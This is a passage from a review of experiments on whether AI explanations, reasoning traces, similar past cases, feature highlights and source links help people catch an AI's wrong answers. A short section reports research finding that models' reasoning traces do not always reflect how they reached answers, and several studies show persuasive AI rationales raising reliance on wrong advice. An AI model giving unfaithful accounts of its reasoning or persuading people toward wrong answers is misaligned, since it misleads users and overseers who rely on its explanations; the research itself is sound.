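| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
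| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

These results don't support the paper's main claims. The introduction says that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust of the five. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants knew too little about the subject to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but it means the explanations gave participants some basis for judging the answer.

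The trace group accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. Its *d′* was as high as that of the group given two-sided explanations. These results contradict the abstract, which also claims that traces and supporting explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. All five groups did poorly. For comparison, someone who accepts 90% of right answers and half of the wrong ones would have a *d′* of 1.28.

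People caught the fewest errors with the supporting explanation and the most with the two-sided explanation, but each detection rate rests on only about 100 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely cause. No explanation's detection rate differed from the answer-only rate by more than 8 points. Acceptance of right answers rose with the trace and the supporting explanation, but only just enough to reach the 14-point threshold. The judgments are not fully independent, because each person made eight, and the main text reports no significance tests. The study therefore gives weak evidence that one-sided reasons make people accept more right answers, and almost none that they change how many errors people catch.

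Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The published percentages for the trace group can be turned back into counts, and these show a wide split:

| Participant's rating of the trace | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 8 of 51 | 55 of 62 |
| Not helpful | 38 of 49 | 20 of 38 |

Participants caught 16% of the errors when they found the trace helpful and 78% when they found it unhelpful. They called the trace helpful for about half of the wrong answers, so the ratings were a poor guide to correctness. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. The difference was much smaller for supporting explanations, where participants caught 40% of the errors (33 of 82) when they found the explanation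 helpful and 50% (9 of 18) when they did not.

One possible reason for the difference is that a raw trace can contain false starts and changes of direction, which may put readers on guard, while an argument written afterwards leaves them out. Palod and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit their results for problems that participants said they could not solve. On those problems, the trace group judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 51.2% for the group with supporting explanations and 46.7% for the answer-only group, which was slightly below chance.

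### Whether traces describe what the model did

A reader who treats a trace as a record of the model's thinking assumes it is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on this, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which found that models are not always faithful to their traces. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 go further and report that a model can reach correct answers even when its trace means nothing to a human reader. Much of this second line of work comes from Kambhampati's own research group.

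The same papers report that correct traces are only loosely correlated with correct answers. This loose correlation matters more for catching errors than unfaithfulness does. If sound traces often lead to wrong answers and flawed traces to right ones, even a reader who could check every step would learn little about whether the answer is right.

Participants in the exam experiment could not tell which explanations came from the process that produced the answer. In 83.0% of cases, they rated the supporting explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and in 56.5% they rated the traces least helpful. But V3 wrote the supporting explanations for answers that R1 had already given, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached those answers.

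### Reasons for predictions and opinions

Language models can also turn another prediction system's output into a readable narrative. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues that studies often don't test whether these narratives help people detect errors better than the AI's output alone. Preference is easier to measure than error detection, and people tend to prefer the narratives.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report a later, larger experiment on how narratives affect decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, accessed in March 2025, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw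 a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each combination of task and explanation had 40 people, who each judged 20 cases and received feedback after every case.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.44), but people who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanation raised reliance less, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this, as in the earlier example of the persuasive reason. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

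Persuasive wording may have other drawbacks. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, though the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also had little to verify in these tasks. They could check that an explanation correctly repeated a student's study time and absences from the table, but those facts are not enough to tell whether the student will pass.

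A field experiment found a similar rise in reliance among people doing real screening work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 evaluators of 48 submissions to a health innovation challenge run by MIT Solve. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners. They worked with no AI, with a bare recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the rationales increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening the evaluators' own judgment. They link this to the mental load of screening many submissions quickly.

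*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that screeners failed more submissions when they had AI help, especially on subjective criteria. The rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise. The theory of verification would predict this, because a screener has no fact against which to check a claim that an idea is unoriginal.

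The 2025 paper also warns that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional submissions with high potential. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows at the screening stage which projects will succeed. For the same reason, the increase in reliance doesn't show how often the evaluators accepted bad advice.

Evaluators often know things the AI does not, such as how a similar project failed in their own district. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people the AI's reasoning makes them trust it more and use less of their own unique knowledge. The paper defines this knowledge as private, tacit or context-specific information that an AI cannot observe or reliably infer. People need to draw on it when the AI's advice conflicts with what they know, so a reason that displaces it would make errors harder to catch even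 if everything in the reason were true.

### Reasons that move common sense

Written arguments can affect people's judgment even on questions they can answer without expert help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and had people rate possible answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote an argument for or against each answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued against the correct answer, the bedroom, because it is shared in many households.

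An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the first test and 0.45 on the second. It also lowered the average rating of right answers, by 0.26 and 0.44 points respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. Together, these changes shrank the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first test, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

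The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could explain part of the change. A comparison within the new study avoids this problem. On the first test, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against. Right answers with an argument in favour averaged 3.84, so most people would presumably still have picked the right answer if they had seen the two side by side. People were also rating plausibility, not deciding whether to follow advice.

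Confident wording can matter as much as a factual mistake in the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, with either sound or flawed rationales. In one example, the answer correctly states that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed rationale begins by placing Miami in California. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt about the reasoning.

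Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended confidently and 84% when it ended with doubt, although the doubt was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or at the click of a button made no significant difference.

In the Miami example, the answer is right even though the rationale is wrong, so rejecting the answer would be a false rejection. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice bad reasoning, not whether they catch wrong answers. Participants said they used the rationales to check the model's logic, and some said they looked for the step where it went wrong. Acceptance was lower when the rationale was flawed, which suggests that some of them did check. But a single sentence expressing confidence or doubt changed acceptance by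 12 points, even though it gave them no reasoning to check.

### The law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of written reasons. The researchers gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, each with four answer choices. ChatGPT-5 recommended an answer for each, and the researchers chose the questions so that six recommendations were right and four were wrong. The students were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of support.

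| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery is stricter than error detection because the participant must both reject the wrong recommendation and choose the right answer from the other three. The error detection rate with ChatGPT-5's explanations was therefore at least 47.5%, and probably higher. These participants also followed more of the right advice, so they had not simply become warier. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. We can't tell whether they achieved complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without AI.

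The sample is small, with 80 judgments of wrong advice in each group, all on the same four questions. The explanation group recovered in 38 judgments and the recommendation-only group in 22. If the judgments were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The paper reports a highly significant test result for recovery, but it gives the same statistic for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. Separate comparisons between the groups do support the gain in accuracy.

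The first possible reason for the improvement is that an LSAT question is self-contained. It presents an argument and asks, for example, which choice would weaken it. If an explanation claims that a choice contradicts the argument's second premise, a careful reader can check the claim against that premise. ChatGPT-5's text was then more than a stated reason under the three-part test for the apixaban explanations, because the question served as independent evidence.

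But readers could check the expert explanations against the same text too. These came from a commercial preparation guide and from earlier researchers, who wrote matching explanations for the incorrect choices. With them, readers recovered from only 36.2% of the wrong recommendations. The gap between the two kinds of explanation is nine judgments out of 80, which is too small to rule out chance, but it is a reason to look for something else in ChatGPT-5's explanations.

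Cohen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about every answer choice, describing the choice and how it related to the argument. They showed participants the unedited explanations, so someone who received a wrong recommendation could also read an account of the right answer. This resembles the maze with three exits, where Fok and Weld expected that a route to the recommended exit would not help but that routes to all three would. In the apixaban case, the equivalent would be one sentence on who should take 5 mg and another on who should take 2.5 mg. The second might well list the three criteria that the doctor had forgotten.

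### The visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues also tested written reasons on RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and ask which of eight panels completes the pattern. 100 students solved ten puzzles each, with or without AI support, and the AI was again right on six. Students who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of wrong recommendations, the lowest rate of any group with AI support. Those who saw the AI's probability for each panel recovered from 37.5%.

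This difference is weak evidence against explanations, despite its apparent size. The differences among the groups with AI support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. Since the two systems made different mistakes, the researchers had to select puzzles separately for each group, and Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

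The first version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion. It was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract warned that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The August 2026 revision drops the word "persuasion" and concludes that no single kind of support works best on every task.

A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of an explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model. They could revise their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but it rose significantly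 after the explanation.

The researchers looked separately at cases where the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students had the right answer 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. The researchers found no sign that the explanations helped students recover from wrong advice, but with so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect.

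RAVEN puzzles are as self-contained as LSAT questions. A student who reads that the number of triangles grows by one in each row can count the triangles. The explanations still didn't help, so a self-contained question doesn't seem to be enough to make written reasons useful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into shapes and positions takes extra mental effort, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. This is plausible, and it would mean that written reasons help only when they are easy to check.

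The two tasks also differed in what the explanations covered. For the puzzles, Claude was asked to explain only the choice it thought best, so a student who received a wrong recommendation read nothing about the right panel. The models, tasks and quality of the explanations also differed, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. A direct test would use the same LSAT questions and show one group ChatGPT-5's sentences on all four choices and another group only those on the recommended choice. If recovery in the second group fell towards 27.5%, the benefit would have come mainly from reading about the alternatives.

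## Do similar past cases help more than highlighted features?

In one direct comparison, people recovered from 34 of 78 wrong predictions when they saw two similar past cases, and from 16 of 78 when they saw highlighted features. But an earlier comparison found no advantage for similar cases. In one bird-identification experiment, people who saw similar pictures accepted more wrong labels than people who saw no explanation. Much of this conflict seems to come from how each system chose the cases it showed.

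### How each explanation is made

LIME, a widely used method of feature attribution, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results:

output ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is one input, such as a person's age or the presence of the word "clinical", and its weight *w* measures its influence on the output. For a table of facts, the user typically sees a bar for each weight. For text, words that supported the prediction might appear in red and words that counted against it in blue.

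Example-based explanation searches a set of labelled cases, usually the model's training data, for those closest to the present one. The search can compare the inputs directly or use the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. One image classifier describes each picture with 2,048 numbers. If *f*(*q*) and *f*(*g*) are the lists for two pictures, a common measure of distance is

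distance = 1 − *f*(*q*)·*f*(*g*) / (‖*f*(*q*)‖ ‖*f*(*g*)‖),

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction.

A retrieved past case comes with a true label that does not depend on the model's current answer, so users can spot errors in several ways. The retrieved cases' labels may differ from the model's prediction. The model may have misjudged those cases too, which suggests that it is unreliable on cases of this kind. Or the retrieved cases may look nothing like the current one. A highlighted feature has no label to compare with the prediction. For example, users can object that the model gave age too much weight only if they already know how much weight age deserves.

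### Guessing incomes and professions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation by asking 26 people to think aloud as they worked. Half of them judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others read a short biography and judged whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

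Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with predictions from a random forest, an older type of machine-learning model. For eight cases, they also saw LIME weights or highlights. For the other eight, they saw the two closest training cases, with the true label and the AI's prediction for each. The search for these training cases compared the inputs directly, not the model's internal representation. The AI was wrong on six of the 16 cases, so its accuracy was 62.5%.

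The paper breaks down the final answers by whether the AI and the participant's first answer were right, and these rates follow from its counts:

| Task and support | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Right answers when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no AI | 41.0% | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| Income, features | 17.9% | 86.2% | 60.6% |
| Income, similar cases | 38.5% | 90.8% | 71.2% |
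| Profession, no AI | 47.4% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Profession, features | 23.1% | 89.2% | 64.4% |
| Profession, similar cases | 48.7% | 84.6% | 71.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people with similar cases were about as accurate as they had been on their own, but with highlighted features their accuracy roughly halved. When the AI was right, participants answered 114 of 130 cases correctly across both tasks, whichever explanation they saw. The advantage of similar cases therefore came entirely from the cases the AI got wrong, and general wariness cannot explain it. With similar cases, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone on both tasks.

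Chen and colleagues compared each type of explanation with working alone. When the AI was wrong, highlighted features significantly reduced accuracy for professions (*p* < 0.01) but not for incomes (*p* = 0.09), and similar cases made no significant difference on either task. They report no direct test of one explanation against the other and call all their numbers exploratory. A difference of 34 to 16 out of 78 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the judgments were independent, but each person made several. Most participants also used machine learning often or considered themselves experts, so they may have understood better than most people what a misjudged similar case implies.

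The experiment had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The wrong prediction itself could therefore have caused the fall in accuracy, and the highlights may have had little effect either way.

### Where the advantage came from

The paper also records whether the AI had judged the two neighbours correctly. Combining its counts for both tasks gives this:

| The AI's record on the two neighbours | Among the AI's wrong predictions | Participants then answered correctly | Among the AI's right predictions |
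|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 of 78 | 9 of 33 | 93 of 130 |
| One wrong | 22 of 78 | 5 of 22 | 37 of 130 |
| Both wrong | 23 of 78 | 20 of 23 | 0 of 130 |

Two misjudged neighbours appeared only when the current prediction was also wrong, and participants nearly always acted on the warning. A single misjudged neighbour was almost uninformative, because it appeared equally often with right and wrong predictions (28% of each). In cases without two misjudged neighbours, participants recovered from 14 of 55 wrong predictions (25%), barely better than the 21% they managed with highlighted features.

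Feature attribution can also contain evidence of an error, but in a form that people overlook. The paper marks explanations in which the weights for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. These made up 41 of the 78 explanations for wrong predictions but only 23 of the 130 for right ones, so they were about three times as common when the AI was wrong. Participants made little use of this, recovering from 22% of the wrong predictions with balanced weights and 19% of the others.

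The recordings revealed three routes by which people overrode the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome: they already had a firm answer that differed from the AI's. One participant ignored the prediction for a truck driver after reasoning that hauling private goods pays well.
- Intuition about the features: they found something in the explanation that undermined the prediction. When the AI called someone a teacher, one participant noticed that the biography mentioned the same kind of art venues as its two neighbours, both professors, and correctly chose professor.
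- Signs that the AI was unreliable: they saw that it had misjudged similar people, or suspected it of bias or of missing the context.

Highlights seem to weaken the first route. One participant said the interface led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. In the biography task, participants with highlights switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they had disagreed with the explanation.

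The second route can also mislead people. When the AI and the participant's first answer were both right, participants who saw features still ended up wrong 6 out of 95 times, mainly because they objected to some detail, such as the size of a weight. Participants who saw similar past cases ended up wrong 0 out of 88 times.

Participants' preferences did not reflect these results. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with similar cases.

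Copying the label of the closest neighbour would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on professions, so participants must have combined the neighbours with their own judgment. The paper suggests that similar cases should especially help people who know little about a task, since a misjudged neighbour is easy to spot without expertise. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%, but a group picked for its low scores would probably score higher the second time anyway.

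### Easy and hard decisions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, compared showing people highlights with showing them only the prediction, which the think-aloud study had not done. They gave 200 people biographies from the same five professions, with predictions from a simple text classifier. LIME highlights appeared for 97 people, while the other 103 saw only the prediction. Each person judged five cases where the classifier was wrong and 14 where it was right.

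The researchers measured how hard each decision was by how far people disagreed about it without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8.

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five choices. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. The 14 cases the AI got wrong had scores from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

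On easy decisions, people accepted fewer wrong predictions with highlights than without. Acceptance rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with highlights, and on the hardest decisions people accepted more wrong predictions with highlights than without. In the fitted model, the two groups' acceptance rates are equal at a difficulty of about 0.5, where roughly 60% of unaided people agree on an answer.

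This change in the effect with difficulty was statistically significant for accepting the wrong prediction (*p* = 0.039) but not for choosing the correct profession (*p* = 0.118). The two groups did not differ significantly on easy, medium or hard decisions taken separately. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that highlights become less helpful as decisions get harder, but weak evidence that they increase overreliance on the AI in the hardest ones.

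The pattern fits the earlier case of the pharmacist who knew the apixaban rule and could spot the error as soon as the right numbers were highlighted. When a biography plainly describes a surgeon, highlights on "university" and "research" show how the AI came to say professor, but when the reader can't decide between the two jobs, the same words look like good reasons for professor.

A difficult task here is one where several answers seem plausible, not one that takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in harder tasks when they made its answers easy to verify. The larger mazes took more work, but each had one clear solution.

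At every level of difficulty, both groups also chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people without AI did. So at least part of the drop in accuracy with highlighted features in the think-aloud study probably came from seeing a wrong prediction. The highlights may simply have failed to offset that effect, whereas the similar cases did offset it.

### Birds that look alike

Example-based explanations suit pictures because people can compare two images without knowing what the model computed. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested this with 709 people in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022). Each person decided whether an AI had labeled pictures correctly. About half the people saw birds, and the rest saw everyday objects. Half the labels were wrong.

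One group saw no explanation, and another saw up to five nearest neighbours from the species the AI had named. Two other systems reordered the neighbours by how well small patches of the pictures matched, such as one bird's head with another's, and drew boxes around the matching patches. Some people saw the same reordered pictures without the boxes.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later chose the neighbours differently. They showed 33 people five pictures from the species the AI had named, and 27 people one picture from each of the AI's five most probable species. The table combines the main bird results from both papers and includes only the better of the two patch-matching systems.

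| Study and explanation | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: none | 41.2% | 89.9% | 1.05 |
| 2022: nearest neighbours from the named species | 33.2% | 96.3% | 1.35 |
| 2022: reordered neighbours without boxes | 38.8% | 92.7% | 1.17 |
| 2022: the same neighbours with boxes | 53.5% | 86.0% | 1.17 |
| 2023: five pictures from the named species | 22.3% | 91.0% | 0.58 |
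| 2023: one picture from each of five species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 0.82 |

The 2022 paper does not report every rate in the table, but the missing ones can be calculated from its figures for overall accuracy and acceptance. The values of *d′*, which measures how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, are calculated from these average rates.

In the 2022 study, people shown plain nearest neighbours had the lowest error detection, even lower than people shown no explanation. But the groups used different classifiers and saw different pictures, so some of the gap may come from differences in the errors themselves. The group without an explanation also saw examples, because everyone saw six pictures of the named species before each decision, so more pictures of that species could add little new information.

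The boxes allow a fairer comparison because both groups saw pictures from the same classifier and only the boxes differed. People with boxes rejected about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels and about 7 points more of the right ones. Their *d′* did not change, so the boxes made people more likely to reject labels but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Overall accuracy still rose significantly, from 65.7% to 69.7%, because half the labels were wrong and people without boxes had accepted too many of them. The paper reports significance tests for overall accuracy but not for the error detection rate.

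Nguyen and colleagues suggest people were wary partly because some boxes marked irrelevant patches, such as background, which may have made them doubt the AI.

On everyday objects, people did best with no explanation, judging 81.6% of labels correctly, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% in the groups that saw neighbours. The groups again saw different classifiers and pictures, but the result suggests that people gain little from examples of objects they already recognise.

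### Neighbours from other probable answers

The 2023 experiment is close to the test needed after the LSAT results. Both groups saw five pictures, but one group saw only the AI's choice and the other also saw the alternatives. People who saw the alternatives rejected more than twice as many wrong labels. Their *d′* was also higher, which means they were better at telling right labels from wrong ones and not just warier.

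The paper's main text reports no significance test, but a gap of 27 points over some 900 judgments is unlikely to be chance, even though judgments by the same person are related. Each participant judged 30 birds, about half of them with wrong labels. The participants came from the researchers' own university, and the main text does not mention assigning them to the groups at random.

Suppose an AI labels a photo of a tern as a Caspian tern and shows the user five photos of Caspian terns. All five look much like the bird in question, so the label seems right. If the user also sees another tern species, they can look for differences between the species and may find that the other one is a better match.

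The extra caution also led people to reject more correct labels. The classifier was right about 88.6% of the time in normal use, so it would make about 114 errors in 1,000 pictures. If people accepted labels at the same rates as in the experiment, showing them the alternatives would help them catch about 31 more of those errors but lead them to reject about 99 more correct labels. That would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label did more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

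### How the choice of neighbours can hide an error

If every neighbour comes from the class the AI predicted, every label agrees with the prediction, so the labels give no evidence of whether it is right. The user can discover an error only by noticing that the pictures don't match, which is hard because the system has picked the most similar pictures it could find.

| How the system picks cases | What could expose an error |
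|---|---|
| Nearest cases overall, with the AI's record on each | Different true labels, past mistakes or a poor match |
| Nearest cases from the predicted class | A poor match |
| Only cases the AI judged correctly, one from the predicted class and one from another | A better match with the other class |
| The nearest case from each of several probable classes | A better match with any of the alternatives |

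The third row describes the earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples over features. Chen and colleagues point out that the AI had judged all the examples correctly, so participants could never see it fail on a similar case. In their own study, seeing such failures accounted for most of the recoveries. They also suspect that Wang and Yin's examples were not consistently similar to the case in question. Neither explanation has been tested directly, since the two studies differed in other ways.

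Searching for similar cases in the model's internal representation can make the problem worse, because the representation may place two cases close together for the same reason that the model confused them. In a study of bird identification by Nguyen and colleagues, the correct species was among the classifier's ten most probable answers 98.6% of the time. When they picked whichever of those ten species had the picture closest to the bird in the classifier's representation, they got only 60.2% of the birds right. A separate network that they trained to compare pairs of pictures got 87.7% right. The pictures therefore contained enough information to separate the species, but the classifier's measure of similarity missed much of it.

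Similar cases can also make an error look reasonable. Ford and Keane report that in a study by Kenny and colleagues, people judged a model's errors as less wrong when they were shown nearest neighbours. Suppose a system reads a handwritten 9 with an open top as a 4, and shows other open-topped 4s as its neighbours. A reader can see why the system made the mistake and may judge it less harshly, while still knowing that the digit is a 9. Rating an error as less wrong is therefore not the same as accepting it. But where the reader doesn't know the right answer, as with similar birds, the resemblance could lead them to accept the error.

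One response is to choose examples that represent a class well instead of those closest to the case. Feature-guided neighbour selection, a 2025 method, does this using feature importance. Users shown these examples rated misclassifications as less correct, whereas Kenny and colleagues had found that plain nearest neighbours led users to rate them as more correct.

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, replaced retrieved cases with generated pictures. An entomologist described visible traits, such as "fuzzy orange", that separate five species of wild bee, and an image generator produced pictures of bees with each trait. The system uses the classifier's internal representation to compare these pictures with a photograph, then shows the user which traits it found. Unlike past cases, the pictures have no recorded outcomes, but a user can check in the photograph whether the bee is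 orange.

In the experiment, each participant saw two wrong predictions among ten photographs. The researchers chose errors where the explanation matched the wrong species, so participants could catch them only by noticing that the traits didn't fit the photograph. The 34 people who saw the explanation agreed with 23.5% of the wrong predictions (16 of 68), while the 41 who saw only the prediction agreed with 29.3% (24 of 82). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

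If a system retrieves only people who took 5 mg, its cases will always seem to support giving the apixaban patient 5 mg. It could instead show the closest patients on each dose. The doctor might then notice that the patients on 2.5 mg were similarly old and light, with similarly high creatinine, and ask why this patient should get more, which would be a reason to look up the dosing rule.

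## Do source documents help people catch wrong answers?

Source documents help people catch some wrong answers, but far fewer than the apixaban example might suggest. In the most direct test, people rejected 31.8% of an AI's wrong answers when it linked to sources and 21.8% when it gave only the answer. The researchers had checked that the links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, but most participants never opened one.

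### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

An early experiment gave people either a set of documents or a language model's account of them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims were true. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people, and checking each claim required at least two Wikipedia sentences. The model was GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

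Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The five groups of 16 saw different material:

- the claim alone
- the claim with ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had ranked as most relevant
- the claim with a short explanation, in which ChatGPT used the same ten passages to say whether the claim was true and why
- the claim with both the passages and the explanation, which cited the passages
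- the claim with ChatGPT's arguments for and against it

Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with passages, 74% with an explanation, and 59% with the claim alone. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. But the groups' accuracy differed widely on the 22% of claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
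|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on whether a claim was true or false. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

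The group given passages never saw a verdict it could reject, so its 54% is not an error detection rate. The groups also differed in two ways, since the other group had AI advice but no documents. Seeing a wrong verdict might in itself have made people more likely to agree with it, as wrong predictions seemed to do in the experiment on guessing professions. A group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation or passages would have helped to separate the effects of the advice and the documents.

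Comparing the group that had both the passages and the explanation with the group that had only the explanation is fairer, because both groups saw the same verdicts. Adding the passages raised error detection from 35% to 43%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.15). With 16 people in each group, the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 22. The experiment therefore can't show whether documents help people reject a wrong verdict they have already seen.

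Participants' accounts suggest that the documents did help some of them. When people who had both the passages and the explanation overruled a wrong explanation, they mostly relied on the passages (63.5% of cases). People with only the explanation had to find the fault in the explanation itself, and in 40.7% of cases they caught ChatGPT contradicting itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

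The passages were also an imperfect check, because ChatGPT had worked from them too. The search program found all the evidence needed for 163 of the 200 claims in the test set. Converting the published percentages back into counts shows how this affected the model:

| Evidence in the ten passages | Claims | ChatGPT's wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 163 | 32 (20%) |
| Incomplete | 37 | 12 (32%) |

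In 12 of ChatGPT's 44 errors, even a person who read every passage would have lacked something needed to check the claim. Although the passages were independent of the model's wording, the model and the user relied on the same search.

Incomplete evidence misled people even when ChatGPT was right. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. ChatGPT correctly said that the evidence did not support this, but one participant, who had found only a couple of tours in the passages, judged the claim true. People who saw passages were more confident than people who saw only explanations, whether they were right or wrong.

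### Links below an answer

Kim and colleagues varied sources and explanations separately, so their experiment can show what each adds to an AI's answer. They wrote 32 factual questions, each with two possible answers, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one explanation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Responses with sources listed three web links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models.

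The table shows how the 308 participants responded, with *d′* calculated from the published rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

A negative *d′* means that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Participants did so here because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads people. Sources modestly improved participants' judgments, from below chance to slightly above it. Even with sources and no explanation, participants accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

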